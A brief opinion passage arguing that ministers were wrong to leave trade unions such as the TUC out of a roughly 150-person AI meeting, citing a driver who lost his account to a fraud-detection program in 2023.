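Ministers could have been right about hacking and still wrong to leave out every trade union, because their foresight did not help a driver who had lost his account to a fraud-detection program in 2023. Inviting the TUC would have added one organisation to a meeting of about 150 people, and the institute could still have run the same tests.
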